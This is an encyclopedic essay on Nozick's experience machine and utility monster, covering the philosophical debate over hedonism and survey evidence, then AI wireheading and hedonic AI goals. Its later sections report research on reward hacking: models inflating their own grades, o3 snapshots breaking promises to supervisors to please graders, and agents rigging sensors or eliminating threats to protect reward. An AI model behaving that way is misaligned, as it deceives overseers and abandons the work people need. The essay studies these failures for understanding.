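# Nozick's Experience Machine and Utility Monster in Debates about AI Goals

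## The experience machine and the case against hedonism

The experience machine and the utility monster are thought experiments from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick's defence of a minimal state. The machine offers a lifetime of whatever simulated experiences a person likes. The monster is a creature that benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that maximising total welfare would mean giving it everything. Writers on artificial intelligence use the machine to discuss systems that seize control of their own reward or are told to make people happy, and the monster to discuss digital minds that might gain far more from resources than humans do.

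Each thought experiment challenges a different part of classical utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, and classical utilitarians also hold that welfare is pleasure. The theory therefore makes one claim about what makes a single life go well and another about how to combine the welfare of many people. A person can accept either claim without the other, since a hedonist may refuse to sum pleasures across people and a utilitarian may measure welfare by something other than pleasure.

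Hedonism is the view that a life is good or bad for the person living it only through its pleasure and pain. It is the best-known mental-state theory, meaning a theory on which only how a life feels from the inside affects how well it goes. Nozick's experience machine is an objection to all such theories. His utility monster is an objection to aggregation, which means adding gains and losses across different people, so that one person's large gain can outweigh others' losses. Nozick's alternative to aggregation is the side constraint, a limit on how anyone may treat a person that no total benefit overrides.

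### The machine in 1974 and 1989

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. The person chooses two years of experiences from a large library, comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years, and repeats this for life. While in the tank, they don't know they are there. Everyone else can plug in too, so no one has to stay out to look after others, and Nozick tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines. He adds that a few moments of distress before plugging in should matter little compared with a lifetime of bliss.

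Nozick expects readers to refuse, and gives three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person, but someone long in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither courageous nor kind nor witty, so he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine limits its user to a world no deeper than humans can construct, which is a loss to anyone who hopes for contact with something deeper.

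Nozick considers two further machines that might seem to answer some of these complaints. A transformation machine, which turns people into whoever they would like to be, addresses the complaint that a person in the tank is just a blob. Nozick thinks people would still not use it and then plug in to the experience machine. A result machine, which brings about any result the person would have produced, addresses the complaint that a person in the tank makes no difference to the world. Nozick is disturbed that all these machines live people's lives for them. He suggests that perhaps people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

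Nozick ends the passage by arguing that, until someone works out what matters to people besides experience and shows that the answer does not carry over to animals, nobody can reasonably claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them. Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, observes that these four paragraphs look like a digression in their chapter, and compares them to a Rorschach test in which different readers find different arguments. In the 1974 text, Nozick writes about what "matters to us" and never mentions welfare.

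Nozick clarified the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). In this version, a person chooses whether to enter the machine for the rest of their life, without breaks. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and an optional random device supplies uncertainty. Nozick now asks explicitly about value, namely whether a life in the machine would be at least as good as any other because all that matters in a life is how it feels to the person living it. Preferring the machine to a life of torture would not show that it is. Nozick does not object to temporary use, which might teach a person something. He grants that a shared illusion, with everyone in the same tank, might be less objectionable, but he does not think it would be enough. He also gives an example without a machine. Few people would want their children to have a very satisfying life that rested on undetected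 deceptions, with friends who snicker at their art and a spouse who has secret affairs.

In the 1989 text, Nozick also holds that connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important. He therefore rejects the explanation that the machine is bad for people simply because most of them happen to want reality and would not get it. That explanation follows from preference theory, the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are in fact satisfied. Bramble (2016) concludes in *The Experience Machine* that the thought experiment threatens preference theory as well as hedonism. Some people would happily plug in, and preference theory seems to imply that the machine is best for them, but Bramble's sense is that most of us think those people are making a mistake.

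### From refusing to plug in to rejecting hedonism

The quickest route from the refusal to a verdict on hedonism is a deduction, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out like this:

1. If hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect to the machine.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people would not connect.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is flawed because people can fail to want what is good for them. Hedonism could therefore be true even if nearly everyone refused to plug in. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) attributes the inference's appeal to an ambiguity in the word "matters". Something can matter to people in the sense that they care about it or that it makes their lives go better, and Nozick needs an argument to get from the first sense to the second. Silverstein imagines a world where tobacco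 companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone craves smoking for its own sake, takes no pleasure in it, and turns down a cure. Their desire to smoke would not make smoking good for them.

Bramble thinks this criticism misunderstands Nozick's argument. On Bramble's reading, the imagined choice serves only to prompt the intuition that plugging in would not be best for a person. Hedonism entails that it would be best, so if the intuition is correct, hedonism is false. This argument is valid, and its success depends entirely on whether the intuition deserves trust.

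There is also a more modest argument, an inference to the best explanation, which Weijers and Nicholls tentatively rank as the best version. Slightly compressed, it runs:

1. By stipulation, life in the machine feels much better than life in reality.
2. Told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people still prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that they value reality for its own sake.
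4. The best explanation of their valuing it is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure is good for people in itself.
6. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

The argument depends on how people respond to the thought experiment and why, but it doesn't require them to be infallible about their own good. Philosophers have been running surveys since about 2010 to study both the responses and the reasons behind them.

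### What people choose, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave one of seven scenarios to each student in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality, as Nozick expected. But some of their reasons weaken the result as evidence against hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of the refusers ignored a stipulation, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down, and 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could also give. Even without the 34%, refusers outnumber accepters by about three to one.

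A deeper worry is status quo bias, an unjustified preference for leaving things as they are. People who consider Nozick's offer already live in reality, so the bias would favour refusal whatever they thought about pleasure. De Brigard (2010) tested for this bias in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the scenario. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

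In the version that commentators cite most, only 3 of 24 students chose to leave the machine for reality. The students had read that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security prison. Retellings often omit this detail, which could explain the result without any bias. The more informative version promised a real life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Both Nozick and a hedonist should expect people to leave the machine for that life, since it offers both reality and plenty of pleasure, but half the students stayed. In a third version, which stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed.

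Weijers tried to design a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and must now choose one permanently. About 55% of roughly eighty students said the machine would be best for Boris himself. This bears on Bramble's defence that, without affecting people's judgement about what is best for someone, a bias may explain why they would not plug in. Weijers asked for that judgement, and the large majority for reality disappeared.

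It is harder to say how much of the shift comes from status quo bias. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides for a later talk, Weijers (2018) splits the gap of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and Boris's into three stages. Removing irrelevant features from the story accounts for the largest part, 16 points. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounts for 12, and giving the stranger a half-and-half past accounts for another 12.

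There is a rival explanation too. The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who stay put are holding on to things they have good reason to value, such as their relationships and their home, and Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, accepts that this fits both de Brigard's results and his own. Weijers had by then tested the part about relationships. Offered a cleaned-up machine that simulates improved versions of their favourite people, 42% of 140 American online workers said that accepting would be best for them. Among another 101, who read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% said so. Weijers takes this as bad news for Nozick, because reality without one's family turns out not to be very attractive. But it is awkward for hedonists as well. The machine would have supplied the experience of family life in either case, and many people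 seem to have turned it down only while the actual family was still available. (Some may have been thinking of the family's loss, against instructions.)

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes people's refusal to enter the machine to factors such as status quo bias, and now also to risk aversion. He points to virtual environments such as Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment. The parallel seems weak, because Second Life users know where they are and mostly meet other real people there, and the machine takes away both that knowledge and that contact.

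Other changes to the story shift the answers substantially in both directions. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of participants would accept an experience machine and 53% an experience pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects that the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so taking it is not a choice against reality. In 2021, Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is hooked up to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure without a simulated world. Only 5.3% said it was a good future that we should want to bring about, but because the question concerned everybody's future, the answers may reflect moral views as much as views about what is good for a person.

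Philosophical training does not seem to help people judge the case much better. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, included a question about whether they would enter the machine. Of the 1,642 who answered, 77% were against entering and 13% were in favour, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The question's wording leaves room for every distortion described so far, and Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that it might have been better to ask whether entering is rational. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across different versions of the case. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that broke the rules of the story or added to it.

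None of these numbers is strong evidence alone. De Brigard had 24 students per version and gave none of them Nozick's original, so the popular comparison between 3 in 24 and 66 in 79 is between different people in different conditions. Everyone who answered Weijers's questions about Nozick's original and about Boris was a first-year student. But Smith gave a scenario like de Brigard's third one to a broader group in two countries and got 71%, compared with de Brigard's 59%, which suggests that students are not very unusual.

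Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, raises a more basic doubt. People who choose between a machine and reality may be calculating a trade-off, in which case their answers do not directly reveal what they think valuable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, makes a related point against Weijers. Boris's machine life is far more enjoyable than his real one, so a person who thinks that reality is good in itself could still choose the machine because they think pleasure counts for more. De Brigard's students fit this pattern, since 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco. On this reading, a narrow majority for the machine does not support hedonism, which requires that reality count for nothing. Weijers's own conclusion is that the Boris scenario gives no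 strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

### Two lives that feel the same

If trade-offs make the answers hard to interpret, a different comparison can avoid them. In 2006, Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, described two lives that are identical from the inside. One contains a great novel, scientific discoveries, courage and love. The other contains only the experience of these things, in a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most readers feel that they are not. In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) argues that this comparison is the best way to run the objection. Nobody has to decide whether to plug in, so a preference for the status quo cannot affect the answer, and the argument does not appeal to what people want. Lin concludes that the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism, but not a decisive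 one.

Rowland asked 81 online workers about a version of this case. Boris again has to choose, but he will be equally happy either way, the machine will not malfunction, and half of his best experiences so far came from the machine and half from real life. Seventy-three of the 81, just over 90%, said that the real life would be best for him. Respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist should, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a severe flaw. Rowland has a decent answer. Respondents had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. People who thought the lives equally good should also have split about evenly between the two options.

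A better criticism is what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. In these comparisons, choosing reality means giving up no pleasure. Anyone less than completely certain of hedonism should therefore choose the real life as a precaution, so even someone 99% convinced of hedonism would give the same answer as Nozick. Lin can reply that the question is which life contains more welfare, not which one to pick, but Rowland did ask what Boris should pick. Weijers and Nicholls would restore a real trade-off by having people rate two strangers' lives from 1 to 10, one very happy in a machine and the other slightly happy in reality. Unless the vast majority rate the machine life higher, they say, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false. That is a demanding standard for hedonists. The Boris scenario is not quite this test, but its 55% is well short of a vast majority.

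Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that people rank the real life higher but deny that the ranking is about well-being. The novelist and scientist in Crisp's example contributes something to the world, unlike the person in the machine, so the real life is morally better. They think this influences people's judgement about which life is better for the person living it. Rowland told respondents to ignore effects on Boris's family and on society. It is doubtful that people can follow such instructions, given how many of Weijers's and Löhr's respondents mentioned their dependants after reading that they need not. Bramble has no doubt that plugging in would be bad for a person, but finds the identical-lives version weaker for a different reason, which is that it is fairly natural to think two lives with the same experiences are equally good.

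Some hedonists grant the intuition against plugging in but try to explain it away. Silverstein argues that desires that lead to happiness grow stronger over time and come to aim at things other than happiness. A desire to keep track of reality usually leads to happiness, so people come to want reality for its own sake, and this desire shapes their intuitions about a good life. Crisp proposes an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who valued honesty and real accomplishment fared better than those who did not. Either explanation, if true, would account for why people recoil from the machine without assuming that reality is good for them in itself.

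Bramble asks which intuitions about well-being would survive this kind of debunking, since the hedonist needs at least the intuition that pleasure is good. Lin objects to Silverstein's psychological account on similar grounds. Even if happiness did shape all our other desires, it would not follow that happiness is the only thing worth having. The evolutionary explanation has the same gap, because nobody concludes from it that reproductive success is what makes a life go well.

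## Wireheading: when an AI seizes its own reward

Nozick's machine separates pleasure from the achievements and friendships that usually bring it. AI researchers worry about a similar separation in reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more reward over time. Designers choose the reward to track something they want. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one may work out how to alter its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board.

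Wireheading means raising one's reward or pleasure by acting on the mechanism that produces or measures it, instead of achieving what the reward or pleasure should track. The word goes back to experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted an electrode in a part of the brain that administers reward and let the rat stimulate itself by pressing a lever. Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, which led to an early death.

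Yampolskiy also describes an early case in software. Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could change its own rules and rated each one by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule that emerged got a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and listing itself among the rules that had proposed them.

Wireheading is one kind of reward hacking, the wider class of failures in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. They count this as ordinary reward hacking, because the gripper exploited a poor measure of success and left the measuring process alone. The boundary is blurry, since the gripper did block the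 camera's view. The distinction still matters, because designers can replace a badly chosen reward with a better one, but that won't help if the agent can overwrite it.

### Why a reward maximiser would tamper

Africa and Ting prove a simple result about an agent that maximises its total reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. They make three assumptions:

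1. Tampering always yields the maximum reward of 1.
2. Honest work yields at most r per step on average, where r is less than 1.
3. Tampering is available in every situation.

Tampering forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No strategy can beat this, because no step can pay more than 1. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does the best it can gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive for every discount, so even a very short-sighted agent does better by tampering now. Suppose that honest work pays exactly 0.2 per step and γ is 0.9:

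| Strategy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper at every step | 1/(1 − 0.9) | 10 |
| Work honestly once, then tamper | 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 | 9.2 |
| Work honestly at every step | 0.2/(1 − 0.9) | 2 |

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the operators noticed the tampering and shut the agent down after two steps, tampering from the start would be worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, less than a lifetime of honest work. If they took three steps to notice, tampering would be worth 2.71, again more than honest work. An agent that can already earn the maximum reward honestly gains nothing by tampering. The result therefore applies best to hard tasks under weak oversight.

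Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

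On summarisation, the self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under external grading, accuracy was about 0.20. This is hardly surprising, since a model in the selfgrade condition earns nothing extra for a better summary and full reward for writing down a high number. (Models did not always abandon the task. Mistral-7B still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.)

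In the honest condition, where the grade did not affect the reward, the models stopped overrating themselves on arithmetic and film reviews. But on summarisation their grades still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Control over the reward explains roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation, and the rest is overconfidence the models show anyway. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades do not affect their reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy the models.

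An agent may also wirehead when doing its task would bring it more reward. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) could refill their own satiation signal, which had a provable cap on the total reward it could provide. They ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the optimal policy in every setting the researchers checked. Capping the reward did not prevent wireheading, but a modest penalty for each refill brought the agents back to the task.

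### The delusion box

Changing a single number is cruder than Nozick's machine, which replaces everything a person sees and hears. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analyse a closer parallel, a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose its own observations. The agent writes a program, the box applies it to the incoming data, and the agent receives the output. Their agents are idealised learners based on AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent that no real computer could run exactly.

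Three of their four agents use the box. The reinforcement learning agent programs it to report a constant reward of 1, and it doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.2, that is about 56%. The goal-seeking agent's designers defined its goal as a pattern in its observations, so it makes the box produce the shortest sequence that fits the pattern. The prediction-seeking agent, which scores by predicting its next observation, makes the box output something easy to predict.

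The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the world from observations it scripted itself.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learning agent to a human drug user, but they point out that it can still reason and receive information because it only has to falsify its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations, so they stop receiving information about the world. This makes them more like the person in Nozick's tank, although that person is unaware of being in a tank.

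Nozick complained that the machine confines its user to a world no deeper than humans can construct, and the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box for a similar reason. But the agent has no wish to do anything or to be a certain sort of person, and even its contact with reality depends on how its designers define knowledge. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated several knowledge-seeking agents in small grid worlds. Those that sought the most unpredictable observations, as Ring and Orseau say theirs does, kept observing a source of random noise and stopped exploring. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. It would resist the box, but it would poorly serve anyone who wanted something other than knowledge.

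A person in Nozick's tank is harmless to everyone outside it, but a wireheading agent might not be. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the special case they analyse, the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because a change to its code would stop it receiving maximum reward. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Yampolskiy's list of dangers includes a machine that kills people to protect its reward.

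### Agents that would refuse

Nozick's readers can judge life in the tank by what they care about now, and several researchers have argued that an AI could likewise judge wireheading by its current goals. Yampolskiy quotes Stephen Omohundro's example of a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible, and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. The machine could increase the counter directly. But if it represents chess and winning correctly, it will predict that a version of itself that spends its time increasing the counter wins fewer games. That outcome is worse by its present goal, so it leaves the counter alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of Gandhi, who does not want people killed and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them.

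A reinforcement learning agent aims to maximise a reward signal, whereas what Everitt and Hutter call a utility agent has goals about the state of the world. They write that a reinforcement learning agent would enter Nozick's experience machine if offered the chance, but a utility agent would not.

Yampolskiy doubts that this is safe to rely on. He argues that even if an agent predicted the effects of its self-modifications with 99% accuracy, a machine making trillions of decisions per second would go wrong almost immediately. This argument seems too hasty, because few of those decisions would be about self-modification, and a cautious agent could decline any change whose effects it could not predict. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard grants that such agents need an accurate model of the world, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems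 than wireheading, much as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

A more serious difficulty is that someone has to define the goal. Winning at chess is easy to define, but Everitt and Hutter note that "make humans happy" is not. They propose value reinforcement learning, in which the agent is uncertain about its goal and treats reward as evidence about what the goal is. A person might likewise treat their enjoyment of a conversation as evidence that a friendship is going well. Someone who thinks of enjoyment this way has no reason to take a drug that produces it without the friendship.

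An agent can also fake evidence. Suppose a chess agent assigns a 2/3 probability to its true goal scoring a loss as −1 and a 1/3 probability to it scoring a loss as +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. If it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, the reading will look like proof that losing is good. An unconstrained agent gives this plan the maximum value of 1 and carries it out.

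Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions that meet a consistency test. For every state that might result, the agent must expect to observe each reward with the same probability that its beliefs about the goal give to the state deserving that reward. Rigging the sensor fails this test because the agent is certain that it will observe a 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves one. Among the permitted actions, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

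Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this restriction maximises expected utility according to its current beliefs about the goal, which removes the incentive to wirehead. In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with an accurate sensor. The proof covers only one action and one reward, and it assumes that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree whenever its sensors are intact. They leave open how to guarantee this agreement in a realistic system.

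### How well the analogy holds

Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that a reinforcement learning agent is in effect a hedonistic utilitarian, because it treats reward as the utilitarian treats pleasure and is instructed to maximise it. Nozick's argument implies that such a maximiser will choose the experience machine, so Roff finds Ring and Orseau's result unsurprising.

Roff is right about the structure of the choice, and the inference is safer for an ideal reward maximiser than for a person, because people can fail to want what is good for them, while a reward maximiser by definition chooses whatever brings the most reward. But "utilitarian" is the wrong label for the agent, which counts only its own reward and so is more like an egoist. A utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure and might stay out of the machine to help others.

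An AI can also seize its reward without feeling anything. Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense, and saw no reason to think that a system would find losing points painful. In one of Aslanides's simulations, an agent searching for a reward dispenser comes within reach of a tile that will corrupt its observations. It abandons the search and heads for the tile, after which, according to the caption, "every action is bliss". In fact, a number just stays at its maximum. Hedonists think a lifetime of pleasure in Nozick's tank would be good for the person in it, but their view does not imply that an unfelt number is good for the agent. The agent's choice is therefore not evidence for or against hedonism.

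The two cases also differ in who loses. Nozick worries that people who plug in miss out on something in their own lives. When an agent wireheads, its designers lose the work they wanted, while the agent has done what a reward maximiser does. Yampolskiy's comparison with counterfeiting fits wireheading better than the experience machine does. Counterfeiters get money without producing the goods and services that money is meant to measure, and they mainly harm other people.

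### Whether trained systems seek reward

All of this assumes an agent that pursues reward, but training on reward may not produce one. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts away some trash. The robot's computations at those moments concern trash, so training strengthens its tendency to put trash away. If it later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it, since pressing it would only reinforce button-pressing and less trash would get put away. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading because they too have come to care about other things, such as dogs and friends.

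One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't care mainly about reproducing. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs require the agent to explore so thoroughly that a person doing the same would have to try every drug.

The argument has limits. Turner restricts it to policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, and *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer gwern that a broad range of other algorithms do target reward. Turner also admitted in 2022 to not having analysed systems that start out as language models. This is a large gap today because a language model is trained on text about reward and grading before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could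 strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

The best evidence from 2026 comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and similar risks. The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them on fictional documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

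An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In separate tests of coding style, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

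This goes against the spirit of Turner's argument, but Turner proposed a slightly different test, which is whether a system reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A model that breaks its promise still finishes the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary, includes an example that comes closer. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. However, the researchers hand-picked that transcript, and it involves no tampering with the reward.

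It is also unclear how general the finding is. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3 and found no effect. Anthropic's reports on its own models are suggestive but less direct. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that the company has also trained a reward-seeking model on purpose, though this doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

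*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report from December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news about reward hacking, but it doesn't rule out that the models seek reward, because a model that seeks reward will also behave well if it believes that graders reward good behaviour.

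Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish models that value a grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence. Only a model that values approval for its own sake resembles the hedonist who enters Nozick's machine. A model that seeks approval as a means would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader once the grader could no longer affect it.

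## Human happiness as the goal of an AI

A hedonic goal instructs an AI to maximise pleasure or happiness in people or other beings. Unlike a wireheading agent, which neglects the job its designers gave it, an AI with a hedonic goal could put everyone in something like Nozick's machine while doing its job faithfully. Critics usually ask what a very capable system would do to the people it was trying to please.

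### The Hibbard dispute

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that a superintelligence should value human happiness. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to a mailing list called SL4, Hibbard challenged critics to show how a system would go wrong if it met six conditions:

1. It recognises people's emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning how to do so as humans change.
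2. It counts every dead person as maximally unhappy.
3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to add or remove people.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
5. It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
6. It models how people affect each other's happiness.

Some of these conditions do block crude failures. Suppose happiness runs from −1 to 1 and two people score 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.6. An AI that averaged only over the living could raise the average to 0.9 by killing the less happy person. Counting a dead person as −1 blocks this, because the killing would then lower the average to −0.05.

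Another member of the list, Robin Lee Powell, thought the scenario failed immediately because the AI would locate people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the AI should go by expressions of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He argued that most people wouldn't say that someone with permanently active pleasure centres was satisfied with life, since they look for things like love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the AI would share their judgement. If Powell could see that people would not want the treatment, Hibbard saw no reason why an equally perceptive AI would give it to them. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about what makes them happy.

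Powell seems to have the stronger argument. An AI can know that people would object to a procedure and carry it out anyway, if its goal depends only on how satisfied they are. Hibbard's last answer was that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. This gives a protest some weight, but only as a sign of unhappiness, and many years of later satisfaction could outweigh it. Hibbard's first condition also has a loophole, because an AI that learns from humans what satisfaction looks like, and keeps relearning after it has altered them, would be taking its standard from the altered humans.

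### Wanting more than pleasure

*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

Yudkowsky accepts that happiness matters. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody sees them. But he thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and also enjoys it, and the pill supplies only the enjoyment. Reducing all value to happiness would require showing that happiness is the only thing that counts, not just that it plays a part in every decision, or even the largest part.

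For Yudkowsky, an outcome can also be worth less if an outside "puppet master" arranged it, even if the people living in it would never find out. Nozick similarly objected to machines that live people's lives for them, but Yudkowsky has in mind agents powerful enough to adjust people's futures without their knowledge.

A hedonist can reply that this is one man's list of what he cares about, and that people can care about things that do them no good, as Silverstein's imaginary smokers do. This is a fair reply if the question is what makes a life go well. But Yudkowsky is asking where to steer the future, and it's less obvious that what people care about should count in that decision only when it benefits them.

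Luke Muehlhauser uses a two-step argument on people who think a superintelligence should simply maximise pleasure. The first step, in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (Muehlhauser, 2011), is a harsher version of Nozick's machine. Scientists offer to connect you to a machine that gives you maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, and to launch you both into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere. According to Muehlhauser, most people refuse and begin to see that they want other things, such as visiting Costa Rica or helping their loved ones succeed.

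Because people can misjudge their own desires, Muehlhauser's second step appeals to neuroscience. The brain has separate but overlapping pathways for wanting something and for liking it. People with Parkinson's disease have severely depleted dopamine neurons, yet chocolate milk tastes as good to them as ever. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more signs of enjoying it. Rats that had never been short of salt, and so had never found an intense dose of it pleasant, still wanted one the first time they were salt-depleted.

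This is good evidence against the claim that people and animals desire only pleasure, but weak evidence against hedonism, which is a claim about what is good for them. A commenter on the post made a different objection, that someone could accept all the neuroscience and build a machine that stimulates wanting and learning as well as liking.

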